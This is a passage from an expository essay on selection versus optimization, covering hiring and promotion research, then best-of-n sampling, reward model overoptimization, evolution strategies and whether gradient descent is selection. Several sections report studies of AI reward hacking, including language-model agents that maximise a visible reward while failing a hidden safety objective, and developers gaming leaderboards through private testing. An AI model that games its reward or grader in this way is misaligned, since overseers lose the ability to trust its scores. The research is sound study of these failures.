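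| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by what predicted performance before | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Assessment centre (a set of simulated work exercises) | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 |
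| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Some of the changes come from newer data rather than the new approach to correction. Sackett and colleagues have since raised the figure for assessment centres to 0.33. Validities also vary widely between workplaces. For structured interviews, the middle 80 per cent run from 0.18 to 0.66, so an employer can't assume its own interviews will reach the average of 0.42.

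The revision lowers validity estimates less for hiring as a whole than for single methods, because employers can combine several. Across combinations of up to five methods, average validity fell only from 0.51 to 0.47. The ability test now adds much less to a combination, though. Leaving it out of a set of six methods lowered validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones.

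Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend the higher figure for ability tests. They argue that current staff are also a selected group, because firms dismiss weak recruits and promote strong ones out of the job. Most of the data behind the ability estimate came from the American government's aptitude battery, whose manual reports the spread of scores in every sample. Scores varied less in those samples than in the working population, and Ones and Viswesvaran think researchers should correct for that whatever caused it. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, also calls the revision premature, partly because it does not account for each job's complexity.

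Sackett and colleagues reply in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they support correction when the necessary information exists. They object to guessing when a study doesn't say how the firm chose its employees.

Much of this dispute is about which people the staff should be compared with. The working population includes many people who would never apply for a given job, so using it as the baseline exaggerates the narrowing. Ones and Viswesvaran cite evidence that applicants' scores vary only about 10 per cent less than the population's, and would accept an adjustment for that. In the example above, if the 67 per cent was relative to the working population, the adjustment would lower the estimate from 0.36 to 0.33. Their case is reasonable for the older data.

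*A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) analysed 649 validity figures from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation had become more alike in ability. At the extremes, older corrected figures imply that ability scores accounted for 42.3 per cent of the variation in performance (a correlation of about 0.65), and recent ones imply 2.6 per cent (about 0.16). Correcting for range restriction now makes little difference in about three quarters of cases.

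Steel and Fariborzi attribute the drop to rising education, including employers' use of degrees as a stand-in for ability. If they are right, selection alone has weakened the correlation, because the degree requirement has already removed much of the variation that the test would have picked up. But the target may also have changed. Sackett and colleagues cite a review of 113 studies from this century that puts the validity of ability tests at 0.23. The review attributes this to fewer people working in manufacturing and to employers now counting teamwork as part of performance. Ones and Viswesvaran answer that modern jobs demand more ability, and suspect that researchers since 2000 have mostly published studies that went against the old consensus.

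### Promoting the best salesperson

A firm deciding whom to promote knows how candidates perform in their present job but has to guess how they will do in the next one. The *Peter principle*, from a 1969 book by Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull, is the claim that organizations promote people until they reach a job they can't do well.

Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue looked for this pattern among almost 40,000 sales workers at 131 firms, and summarize the results in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Naked Capitalism, 2019). Doubling a worker's sales raised the chance of promotion by about 15 per cent. Among those who became managers, however, those with twice the earlier sales performed 7.5 per cent worse in the new job, measured by their effect on their subordinates' sales. Other parts of a worker's record, which the firms could have used, better predicted performance as a manager.

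Top sellers can be worse managers than the other people a firm promotes, even if selling well doesn't make anyone bad at managing. Suppose a firm has 50 top sellers and 50 ordinary ones, and 10 in each group would manage well. The firm can recognize all 20 and promotes them, but it also promotes 10 other top sellers as a reward. All the ordinary sellers it promoted are then good managers, compared with half of the top sellers. This is collider bias, because sales and management skill look opposed among the people promoted but are unrelated in the pool. The comparison still shows that the firm set a lower bar for top sellers. Two thirds of its new managers are good, which is worse than if it had promoted only the 20 but much better than the 20 per cent it would expect from promoting at random.

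*The Peter Principle* (Lazear, 2003) explains disappointing promotions as regression to the mean. People who meet a high standard have usually been lucky, so their performance falls afterwards even if the firm chose correctly.

A firm that knows high scores are partly luck will raise its standard for promotion. In one of Lazear's examples, ability and luck each have a standard deviation of 1, and a difficult job suits only people whose ability is at least 2. Since half of a high score is luck on average, the firm should require a score of about 4. If luck has a standard deviation of only 0.1, a score just above 2 is enough. Promoted workers still do worse on average than before, but the firm has chosen the right people as often as its information allows.

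In another version, part of what made someone successful is a lasting skill that only the old job uses. A salesperson's knowledge of a product might be one. Performance then drops after promotion even without bad luck, because strength in the first job's special skills doesn't predict strength in the second's.

Lazear's account explains why promoted workers fall short of their earlier performance, but it doesn't explain the results from the sales firms, because regression to the mean shrinks a top seller's expected advantage without reversing it. Under his second version, past sales might have no relation to management performance, but the relation still wouldn't be negative. Benson, Li and Shue found a negative relation, which fits a firm that gives sales too much weight when choosing managers. Lazear also argues that firms rarely reverse promotions, which suggests the decisions were right.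 That is weak evidence, since demoting a manager is awkward even when the mistake is obvious.

A firm might accept worse managers because the prospect of promotion makes its salespeople work harder. Lazear mentions a model by Fairburn and Malcomson in which bonuses give workers a reason to lobby their bosses. Promotions are less vulnerable to lobbying because a boss who gives in has to deal with the consequences, so the firm may promote too many people. A promotion rule can therefore do harm through selection and still do more good by changing how workers behave.

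Promotions are harder to defend as motivation in sales, because firms record each person's sales and can reward them with commission instead. The firms still promoted their best salespeople. Status may motivate people in ways that commission doesn't, but to show that this justifies promoting by sales, someone would have to measure how much sales fall when a firm stops.

### Filters that drop capable applicants

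Many firms apply much cruder rules before anybody reads an application. In the Harvard Gazette's *New study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School says half of American companies screen out people who have been out of work for the past six months or have a gap of more than six months in their work history. Veterans often fail these screens because they describe their skills in words the employer doesn't search for. WorkingNation's *AI-powered hiring systems screen out qualified talent, creating hidden workers* reports that 99 per cent of the largest American companies use software to assess applicants. It lists criminal convictions and the lack of a degree as other common grounds for exclusion.

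Fuller, Raman and colleagues, in *Hidden Workers*, present the people these filters exclude as talent that employers have missed. Some of them could very likely do the jobs, since a gap in employment can follow an illness, a child's birth or a factory closure. But figures on how many firms use a filter don't show how well the excluded applicants would have performed, or whether they would have done worse on average than those who passed.

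Several mild filters can add up to a severe one. If each of four filters independently rejects 15 per cent of capable applicants, together they reject 48 per cent. The employer may hardly notice. Suppose the filters cut a pool of 100 applicants to 50 without regard to ability, and the employer then picks the best of those left. If ability is normally distributed, the best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. The filters mostly harm the people they exclude, especially if other employers use the same ones. An employment gap also grows while the applicant looks for work, so each rejection can worsen the applicant's score without any change in ability.

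### Language models as screeners

Employers now also use large language models to judge applications, and applicants use them to write résumés. Earlier research had found that these models tend to favor text they generated. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether this affects hiring by having models compare résumés they had written with otherwise equivalent ones written by people or other models. It reports that self-preference can distort the evaluation of candidates. Better qualifications don't explain the preference, because the résumés were otherwise equivalent.

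The effect on who is shortlisted could be large even if the effect on the quality of hires is small. In the earlier normal model, target and error each have a variance of 1. If half of the applicants happen to use the same language model as the employer, and this raises their scores by one standard deviation regardless of ability, they get 87 per cent of the places on a shortlist of the top tenth. The average target on the shortlist falls only from 1.24 to 1.12, which an employer would struggle to detect. The losses could be greater if the best applicants were also the most likely to write their own résumés, because the error would then no longer be independent of the target.

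So far nobody in the example has responded to the employer's choice of model, and the bias comes from selection alone. An applicant who learns which model the employer uses and has it rewrite the résumé has changed the unit. This is gaming if the rewrite only raises the score. If it describes the applicant's skills more clearly, it is honest adaptation and may make the score more accurate. If everybody used the employer's model, the bonus would cancel out, but the résumés might also become so alike that the employer could learn less from them.

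Comparing equivalent résumés measures the screener's bias, but not how much applicants' tactics affect real hiring decisions. An employer could separate the two by running its screening model on applications from before such tools existed, when nobody could have written for them. Any errors in that ranking would come from selection. If the errors were different on new applications, that would be evidence of applicants' tactics, provided the jobs and the kinds of people applying had stayed much the same.

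Older selection tests allow a similar comparison, between applicants and current staff. Sackett and colleagues note that applicants have more reason to fake their answers, since staff may take a test only for research. If a questionnaire predicts performance better among staff than among applicants, faking may be one reason. But the two groups also differ in their motivation and in how the employer selected them, so the gap alone can't measure faking.

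### Following the people who were turned away

Only the wartime experiment put a large group of people who would normally have been rejected through the same training as everyone else. Admissions researchers can partly make up for this by following rejected applicants who enroll at other schools. In *Validity Of Admissions Measures in Predicting Performance Outcomes*, Kulatunga-Moruzi and Norman compared applicants whom McMaster University accepted with those it did not, because the usual studies don't show how rejected applicants would have performed. Such a comparison still leaves out applicants whom every school rejected.

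An employer could hire a small random sample of the applicants its filter rejects. If it hired one in fifty, each would count as fifty in the calculations. Their performance would show whether an employment gap predicts anything, how many capable people the filter excludes, and whether a test that seems useless among staff works among applicants. The rare people whose results contradict their scores are also informative. After the pilot experiment, the psychologists studied 15 men who had failed despite scores of 8 or 9 and 16 who had graduated despite scores of 2 or 3, to find out what the tests had missed.

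None of the hiring or promotion studies establishes whether filters ever cause decline, but the same follow-up would help to settle the question. A filter lowers the average only if the people it turns away would have performed better than those it lets through.

In dangerous jobs, giving some rejected applicants a trial can put lives at risk. Twenty of the roughly one thousand men in the pilot experiment had aircraft accidents during training. Four of the accidents were fatal, and all four involved men with scores below 7. There were too few accidents to prove that the tests predicted them. Such a trial would be much less risky for an employer filling office jobs.

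## Machine-learning experiments: picking outputs compared with training on a score

Unlike most employers, a researcher who picks among a language model's answers can check the rejected ones. The researcher can also test selection and training separately, by choosing among a finished model's outputs or by training the model on the score. Institutional records almost never let researchers compare the two.

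*Best-of-n sampling* is pure selection. A model writes n answers to the same question, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The answering model isn't trained on the scores, so it would write the same answers without them. If the chosen answers get worse as n grows, gaming by the model cannot be the reason.

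### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers measure the strength of optimization by how far it has moved the answers from what the original model would write. The usual distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n, this distance depends only on n if no two answers have the same score.

1. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given one. The original model produces every value of u from 0 to 1 with equal probability.
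2. An answer wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n answers could be the winner, so selection makes this one n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before.
3. The logarithm of that ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Among winning answers, ln u averages −1/n.
4. The distance is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 10, this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, and for n = 1,000, it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. Picking from a hundred times as many answers therefore moves the output only about four times as far.

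Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on what any method can gain at a given distance. If the target is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the gain cannot exceed the square root of twice the distance. Best-of-n with a perfect score comes close to this limit:

| Answers sampled | Distance | Largest possible gain | Gain with a perfect score |
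|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

### The target rises and then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of using an imperfect score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target instead. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, whose scores were the proxies.

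As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the reference score rose, peaked and fell. The reference score followed the formula d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the distance, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Under this formula, the gain disappears at four times the distance at which the reference score peaks. If the score peaked at n = 10, for example, it would return to its starting level at about n = 740. Between those two points, the chosen answers are still better than the model's average answer, although milder selection would have done better. Beyond the second point, the chosen answers are worse than that average.

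Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the target mainly to extremal effects, in which strong selection picks answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall, because the target would then keep rising with the score. The fall was smaller with larger reward models.

They also trained the answering model on the same scores by reinforcement learning. The reference score again rose and then fell, this time following d(a − b ln d). This curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at 7.4 times the distance of the peak. But distance is a poor basis for comparing the two methods, because training moves much further from the original model for the same improvement. Each training step starts from the result of the last, whereas best-of-n always searches near the original model.

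When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and reference score at first, but reached a higher peak reference score. Selecting from a fixed model was enough to reproduce most of the pattern found in training. Using a more capable answering model did not make the problem worse. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the two scores. If the models were learning to exploit the score, their results should differ, but two sizes are too few to settle this.

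The similarity need not hold for every kind of scoring error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that distance alone cannot rank methods by vulnerability, because vulnerability also depends on which outputs the score gets wrong. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that earns an absurdly high score. Best-of-100 will find such an answer only about 1 per cent of the time, and repeating the procedure does not raise that rate. A training run that samples a million answers will produce the phrase about 100 times even at its original frequency, and each occurrence can make the phrase more common.

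### Newer tests of both methods

The 2022 experiment used a model's scores as the target. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, and found the same pattern. Accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. Accuracy kept improving under a more cautious version that uses pessimistic estimates of uncertain rewards.

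Other remedies also change how the program chooses an answer without changing the model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a softer form of best-of-n that can be set between picking an answer at random and always picking the top scorer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge answers by how often they win a direct comparison. Ordinary best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking by that standard, but they propose a variant that provably eliminates it.

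Training the proxy on more data improves the results of selection, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a reference model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question, and varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000. The highest reference score that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They found the same growth with a method that imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning, but that method only reweights answers from a fixed model, so it is also selection.

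The effect still appears in actual training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Habits that the reward model scored highly spread to most responses and even to the trained models' written reasoning, which was not explicitly scored. This resembles the correlated responses seen in animal breeding. When a language model regularly checked for such habits and wrote penalties against them, training could continue for longer and the final results improved.

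Some methods train the answering model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the target. Correcting for answer length did not solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

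### Running into a limit

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in environments too simple for the agent to represent its grader. Most were small grids, trees or random networks of states in which an agent moves to collect rewards. The researchers paired a true reward with a proxy and calculated how the agent would act as they optimized the proxy more strongly. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell.

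An invented cleaning robot shows why this happens. The robot gets one point for every room it cleans and one for every room it inspects, but its owner cares only about cleaning. Cleaning a room uses two units of battery, inspecting one uses one unit, and the battery holds 30. At first there is power to spare, and the quickest way to raise the score is to do more of both. The battery runs out at 10 rooms cleaned and 10 inspected, for a score of 20. After that, the only way to raise the score is to clean fewer rooms, because each room left uncleaned frees enough battery to inspect two more. The score climbs to 30 while the number of rooms cleaned falls from 10 to 0.

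Karwowski and colleagues give a general geometric explanation. They describe each way of acting by how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible ways of acting form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid raises both. When optimization reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, which may lower the true reward. A smaller angle between the rewards makes this less likely.

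The researchers generated the rewards at random and mixed them to make the proxies, so the 19.3 per cent is not an estimate for real systems. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which prevented every fall in their tests but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Using the rule requires knowing how far the proxy could be from the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

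Some later work on language models fits the idea of a path that turns. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that parameter updates changed direction much more in training runs where the model exploited shortcuts than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the shortcuts. The resemblance is only suggestive, because these directions describe changes in a network's parameters, not in how often it takes each action.

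*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models into simple grid environments with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Even without any training on the task, leading models scored well on the reward and poorly on the safety objective. Further training did not reliably help, because the models were already good enough to settle into a rewarding strategy before they discovered the safe one. These results are weaker evidence about selection alone than the 2023 results, since a language model might reason about how it is being graded.

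### Choosing among whole models

Developers also select among finished models. Near the end of a project they often have several versions, or checkpoints, with different strengths, and they can use a public benchmark to choose which one to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice at Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions there in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

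To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If the reported margins of about 21 points are the usual 95 per cent intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. But the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would, on average, score about 22 points too high. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, occurs whatever the developer's motives.

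They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, so choosing the second version probably meant choosing the one voters really preferred.

Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. It estimated that luck inflates the score by about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this inflation fades as new votes arrive. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, rightly objects that the critics' simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions and depended on an arbitrary choice of spread. The critics' paper also reports the simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.

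Fresh votes remove luck but not a lasting mismatch between what Arena's voters like and what makes a model useful. A version that wins votes through a pleasing style will keep winning them. Training can create the same mismatch. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that this test uses an AI judge rather than human votes.

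Like the incubation of investment funds, private testing selects among versions, but a company can also use it to game its score. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option, while Arena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. Both sides have an interest, since Arena runs the site and several of the critics worked for Cohere, which enters models on it. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

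### Evolution strategies compared with reinforcement learning

*Evolution strategies* train a model by mutation and selection. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that makes 30 copies of a language model each round, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, and scores the copies. The method then moves the original model's parameters by the average of the noise, weighted by how far each copy scored above or below the mean. The next round starts from the updated model.

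The researchers compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. They rewarded both methods only for short answers. GRPO sometimes learned to produce a few nonsensical symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Evolution strategies reached similar scores without a penalty and without producing nonsense.

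Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick is harder to exploit when many altered copies of the model have to score well, because few tricks still work after random changes to the parameters. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the main comparison covers only one task and eight high-scoring runs of evolution strategies. If each run had a one-in-four chance of exploiting the trick, all eight would still avoid it about 10 per cent of the time.

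Evolution strategies can also weaken abilities that are not being trained. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a small model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with a target number. Its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but with further training its performance on an older test of common sense fell by about 10 per cent from its best level. GRPO caused no such loss. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a larger model on four tasks in turn and got more mixed results.

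| Measure | Evolution strategies | GRPO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | Qiu and colleagues |
| Countdown accuracy, same model | 53.0% | 56.4% | Abdi and colleagues |
| General knowledge after four tasks (77.5% before) | 73.8% | 78.3% | Hoy and colleagues |
| Following instructions after four tasks (79.7% before) | 81.9% | 78.4% | Hoy and colleagues |
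| Total change in parameters after four tasks | 173 | 1.84 | Hoy and colleagues |

The first two rows cover the same model and puzzle, but a different method does better in each, so implementation details can matter more than the choice between selection and gradients.

Hoy and colleagues explain the large change in parameters as a random walk. Noise mostly pushes a model in directions that have little effect on its score, so selection does not correct the movement. The expected squared distance is α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies. With their settings and 4 billion parameters, the formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, almost exactly what they measured.

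If this drift causes the forgetting, the loss of old skills is not a Goodhart effect, because the score never favoured it. It is closer to the drift that raised the replication rate in the faulty laboratory simulation. But Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that most of the movement had little effect on what the model did, and that the model largely kept its other abilities under suitable settings. They think overfitting to small training sets explains the earlier losses better. In that case the losses would come from selecting on the score, which would have favoured whatever happened to work on a few hundred examples.

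Ba and colleagues also found that models trained with GRPO on school mathematics were usually more likely to get a question right on a single attempt, which is the usual score. But in 15 of 18 comparisons they were less likely than the original model to produce at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts, because their answers had become less varied. Evolution strategies improved both measures on average, although their gains on a single attempt were smaller than GRPO's.

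## Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Evolution strategies are clearly a form of selection, yet each round ends by moving a single set of parameters a short distance, much as gradient descent does. The two are similar because, under certain conditions, mutation and selection follow the gradient on average. Whether ordinary training counts as selection depends on what the units of selection are and on whether the model learns from given answers or from rewards.

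### How blind mutation can follow a gradient

Suppose an organism or model consists of a list of numbers x and has fitness f(x). In each generation it leaves two offspring. One is an exact copy, and the other differs by a small random mutation δ. Only one survives, and the fitter one is more likely to survive.

1. If the mutation is tiny, the mutant's advantage in fitness is g·δ, where g is the gradient of f. This product is positive when the mutation points uphill.
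2. The mutant's chance of surviving is therefore about ½ + c(g·δ), where c measures how strongly survival depends on fitness.
3. The average step is the average of δ multiplied by that chance.
4. Mutations in opposite directions are equally likely, so the part with ½ averages zero. If mutations have variance s² in every direction, the other part averages cs²g.

The average step therefore points along the gradient, although nothing in the process ever calculates it.

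Suppose that fitness rises by 3 for each unit of movement east and by 1 for each unit north, and that mutations of length 0.01 go east, west, north or south with equal probability. If survival follows the logistic function, a common rule, an eastward mutant survives 50.75 per cent of the time and a westward one 49.25 per cent. A northward mutant survives 50.25 per cent of the time and a southward one 49.75 per cent. The average step follows the gradient, going three times as far east as north. But its length is about 0.00004, while an actual step has a length of 0.01 if the mutant survives and 0 if it doesn't. Progress along the gradient takes about 32,000 generations to match the random wandering.

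The proof assumes that fitness is a fixed function that doesn't depend on rivals, and that the genome is a fixed number of continuous values. Mutations must be tiny and equally likely in all directions, or the average step will lean towards the directions that mutation favours. A larger population gives the same result if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. The result also holds if interbreeding eventually mixes all the mutations together. In either case, the population can't split into lasting subpopulations, so new species never form.

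Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) prove a related result in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* for a search that tries many random changes and keeps the best. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of training and estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. As the number of tries grows without limit and the permitted size of each change shrinks to zero, the best change converges on the gradient step, provided the surface is smooth and the gradient isn't zero. The search comes from a population genetics model in which selection is strong and mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time.

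No real search gets close to that limit. By Kucharavy and colleagues' formula, a random direction in a space of only 100 parameters has about one chance in 14 quadrillion of lying within 45 degrees of the gradient. Half of all small random changes still lead uphill, so the search makes progress, but much less directly.

### From a population to a single model

Frank gets from selection to gradient descent through the Price equation. Its selection term is the slope of success on a trait multiplied by the trait's variance. With many traits, the slopes form a list f, which he calls the force, and the variances and covariances form a table M, the metric. His force-metric-bias law gives the change in the parameters θ as

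Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where the bias b covers effects such as momentum, in which past movement carries on, and ξ is random noise.

As a population shrinks towards a point, the slope fitted across it becomes the gradient at that point. The variance also shrinks to zero, so the response to selection would disappear unless M came from something else. In gradient descent M is the step size, which an engineer chooses, while in Newton's method it comes from the curvature, so that steps are longer where the surface is less curved. The equation keeps its form, but M no longer measures differences among real units.

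In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that the law classifies algorithms without identifying an evolutionary process that could carry them out, and points out that Frank adds the noise term without deriving it from evolution. Grimmer starts instead from an asexual population in which mutation is blind and fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. In this population, the variance acts as the learning rate, the step size in training. A lineage that begins with one individual has no variation at first, so selection can't move the average. Mutation then produces a variance of μ², and the average moves by μ² times the gradient of log fitness. In the next generation the variance is 2μ², so the same gradient moves the average twice as far.

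The variance would otherwise keep growing, so Grimmer follows only a randomly chosen part of the lineage, which introduces noise of a definite size. In the simplest case, the noise variance equals μ² minus the change in the learning rate. If μ² is 0.0001 and the learning rate drops from 0.0010 to 0.0005, each parameter needs noise with a variance of 0.0006. Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent and many more advanced methods are faithful simulations of evolution once they include this noise. The popular method Adam also needs changes to its momentum. Engineers usually lower the learning rate without adding such noise, so an ordinary training run is not a faithful simulation of evolution.

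### What a single model lacks

The obvious objection to calling gradient descent selection is that it keeps one set of parameters and overwrites it at every step, so nothing competes, dies or leaves copies. It also calculates which way to move instead of trying variants. Buckman defends the comparison in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, arguing that this calculation is just a far more efficient way to get the update that trying variants would produce. That is fair for one small step, but over many steps a population can do things that a single set of parameters can't.

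Grimmer describes a maze in which fitness is constant in the corridors, zero at the walls and higher beyond the exit. The gradient in a corridor is zero, so a single model without noise would never move. But a population spreads along the corridors by mutation until some members reach the exit.

A spread-out population also responds to a smoothed version of the landscape, in which a narrow peak has little influence because few members of the population are on it at any time. This could limit Goodhart effects. A population will tend to miss a trick for raising the score that works only with precisely tuned parameters, while a single model that follows the exact gradient may move straight to it. Qiu and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why evolution strategies avoided the nonsense answers that reinforcement learning sometimes found. The equivalence proofs assume tiny mutations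 or a population that has shrunk to a point, and either assumption removes this protection.

Gradient descent also usually lacks competition between models. In nature, populations can split into species, and a trait's value often depends on what other organisms are doing. A model's error on a fixed set of examples doesn't depend on any other model. Self-play, in which a model trains against versions of itself, is closer to nature in this respect.

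### The dispute over evolution as an analogy

Much of the argument about evolution and AI concerns larger claims than the direction of a gradient step. After the rise of culture, human abilities grew far faster than genes could have changed. Some people expect a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, when something that training created inside a model starts to improve much faster than training improves the model.

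Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Almost all of that learning used to be lost when the animal died. Once culture let people pass on one part in 10,000, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning inside each training step and then delete the results, so they can't get a comparable speedup by starting to keep them.

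Another objection is that the analogy between gradient descent and evolution matches the wrong levels. On this view, evolution mostly designed a way of learning, including the brain's structure and its rewards. In AI, engineers design the way of learning by choosing a network's architecture and training method, and gradient descent corresponds to an animal's learning during its lifetime. Buckman instead compares training to evolution, because both are slow and require enormous amounts of experience, and compares human learning to what a model picks up from the text in front of it. He concedes that large models have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and that they start a conversation far more capable than a newborn.

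Each way of matching the levels fits some of the facts, so neither is a good basis for forecasts. Pope makes a strong argument against using the human case to predict a sudden jump. A model that learns during a conversation and then loses what it learned has a little of the two-level structure he describes. But his mechanism requires the inner learning to have vastly more resources than the outer process, and he doubts that developers would ever find this efficient. In one experimental method, the inner learning used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learning.

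Pope's criticism doesn't affect the mathematical results, because they concern a single step and don't involve an inner learner. Evolution can also illustrate more general points, such as that a learner trained on a reward need not end up wanting that reward. But these points apply to reward-trained learners generally, so they can be argued without mentioning evolution.

### Choosing the unit of training

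If the unit is the model, gradient descent involves no selection under the Price equation. There is only one model, and its share of the population is 1 before and after each step, so the covariance between success and any trait is zero and all of the change occurs within the model.

The result is different if the units are the outputs the model might produce, with each output's probability as its share of the population. Each output is a fixed piece of text, so the within-unit term is zero and the selection term accounts for any change in the average output.

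This applies equally to training on given answers, because a language model normally gives every possible output some probability. The equation therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of training. They differ in why an output becomes more likely. Policy-gradient training is selection because it samples outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a model trains on given answers, an output becomes more likely because somebody supplied it as an example.

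### A model with two possible answers

Suppose a model can only answer A or B, and A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. If p is the probability of A, the average reward is also p. The model stores a number called a *logit* for each answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit.

Biologists describe selection among types with the *replicator equation*. A type's share grows at a rate equal to its current share multiplied by the difference between its pay-off and the average. For A, that rate is p(1 − p).

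The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A's logit rises at a rate of p(1 − p), and B's falls equally fast. Converting logits into probabilities introduces another factor of p(1 − p), so the probability of A grows at a rate of 2p²(1 − p)².

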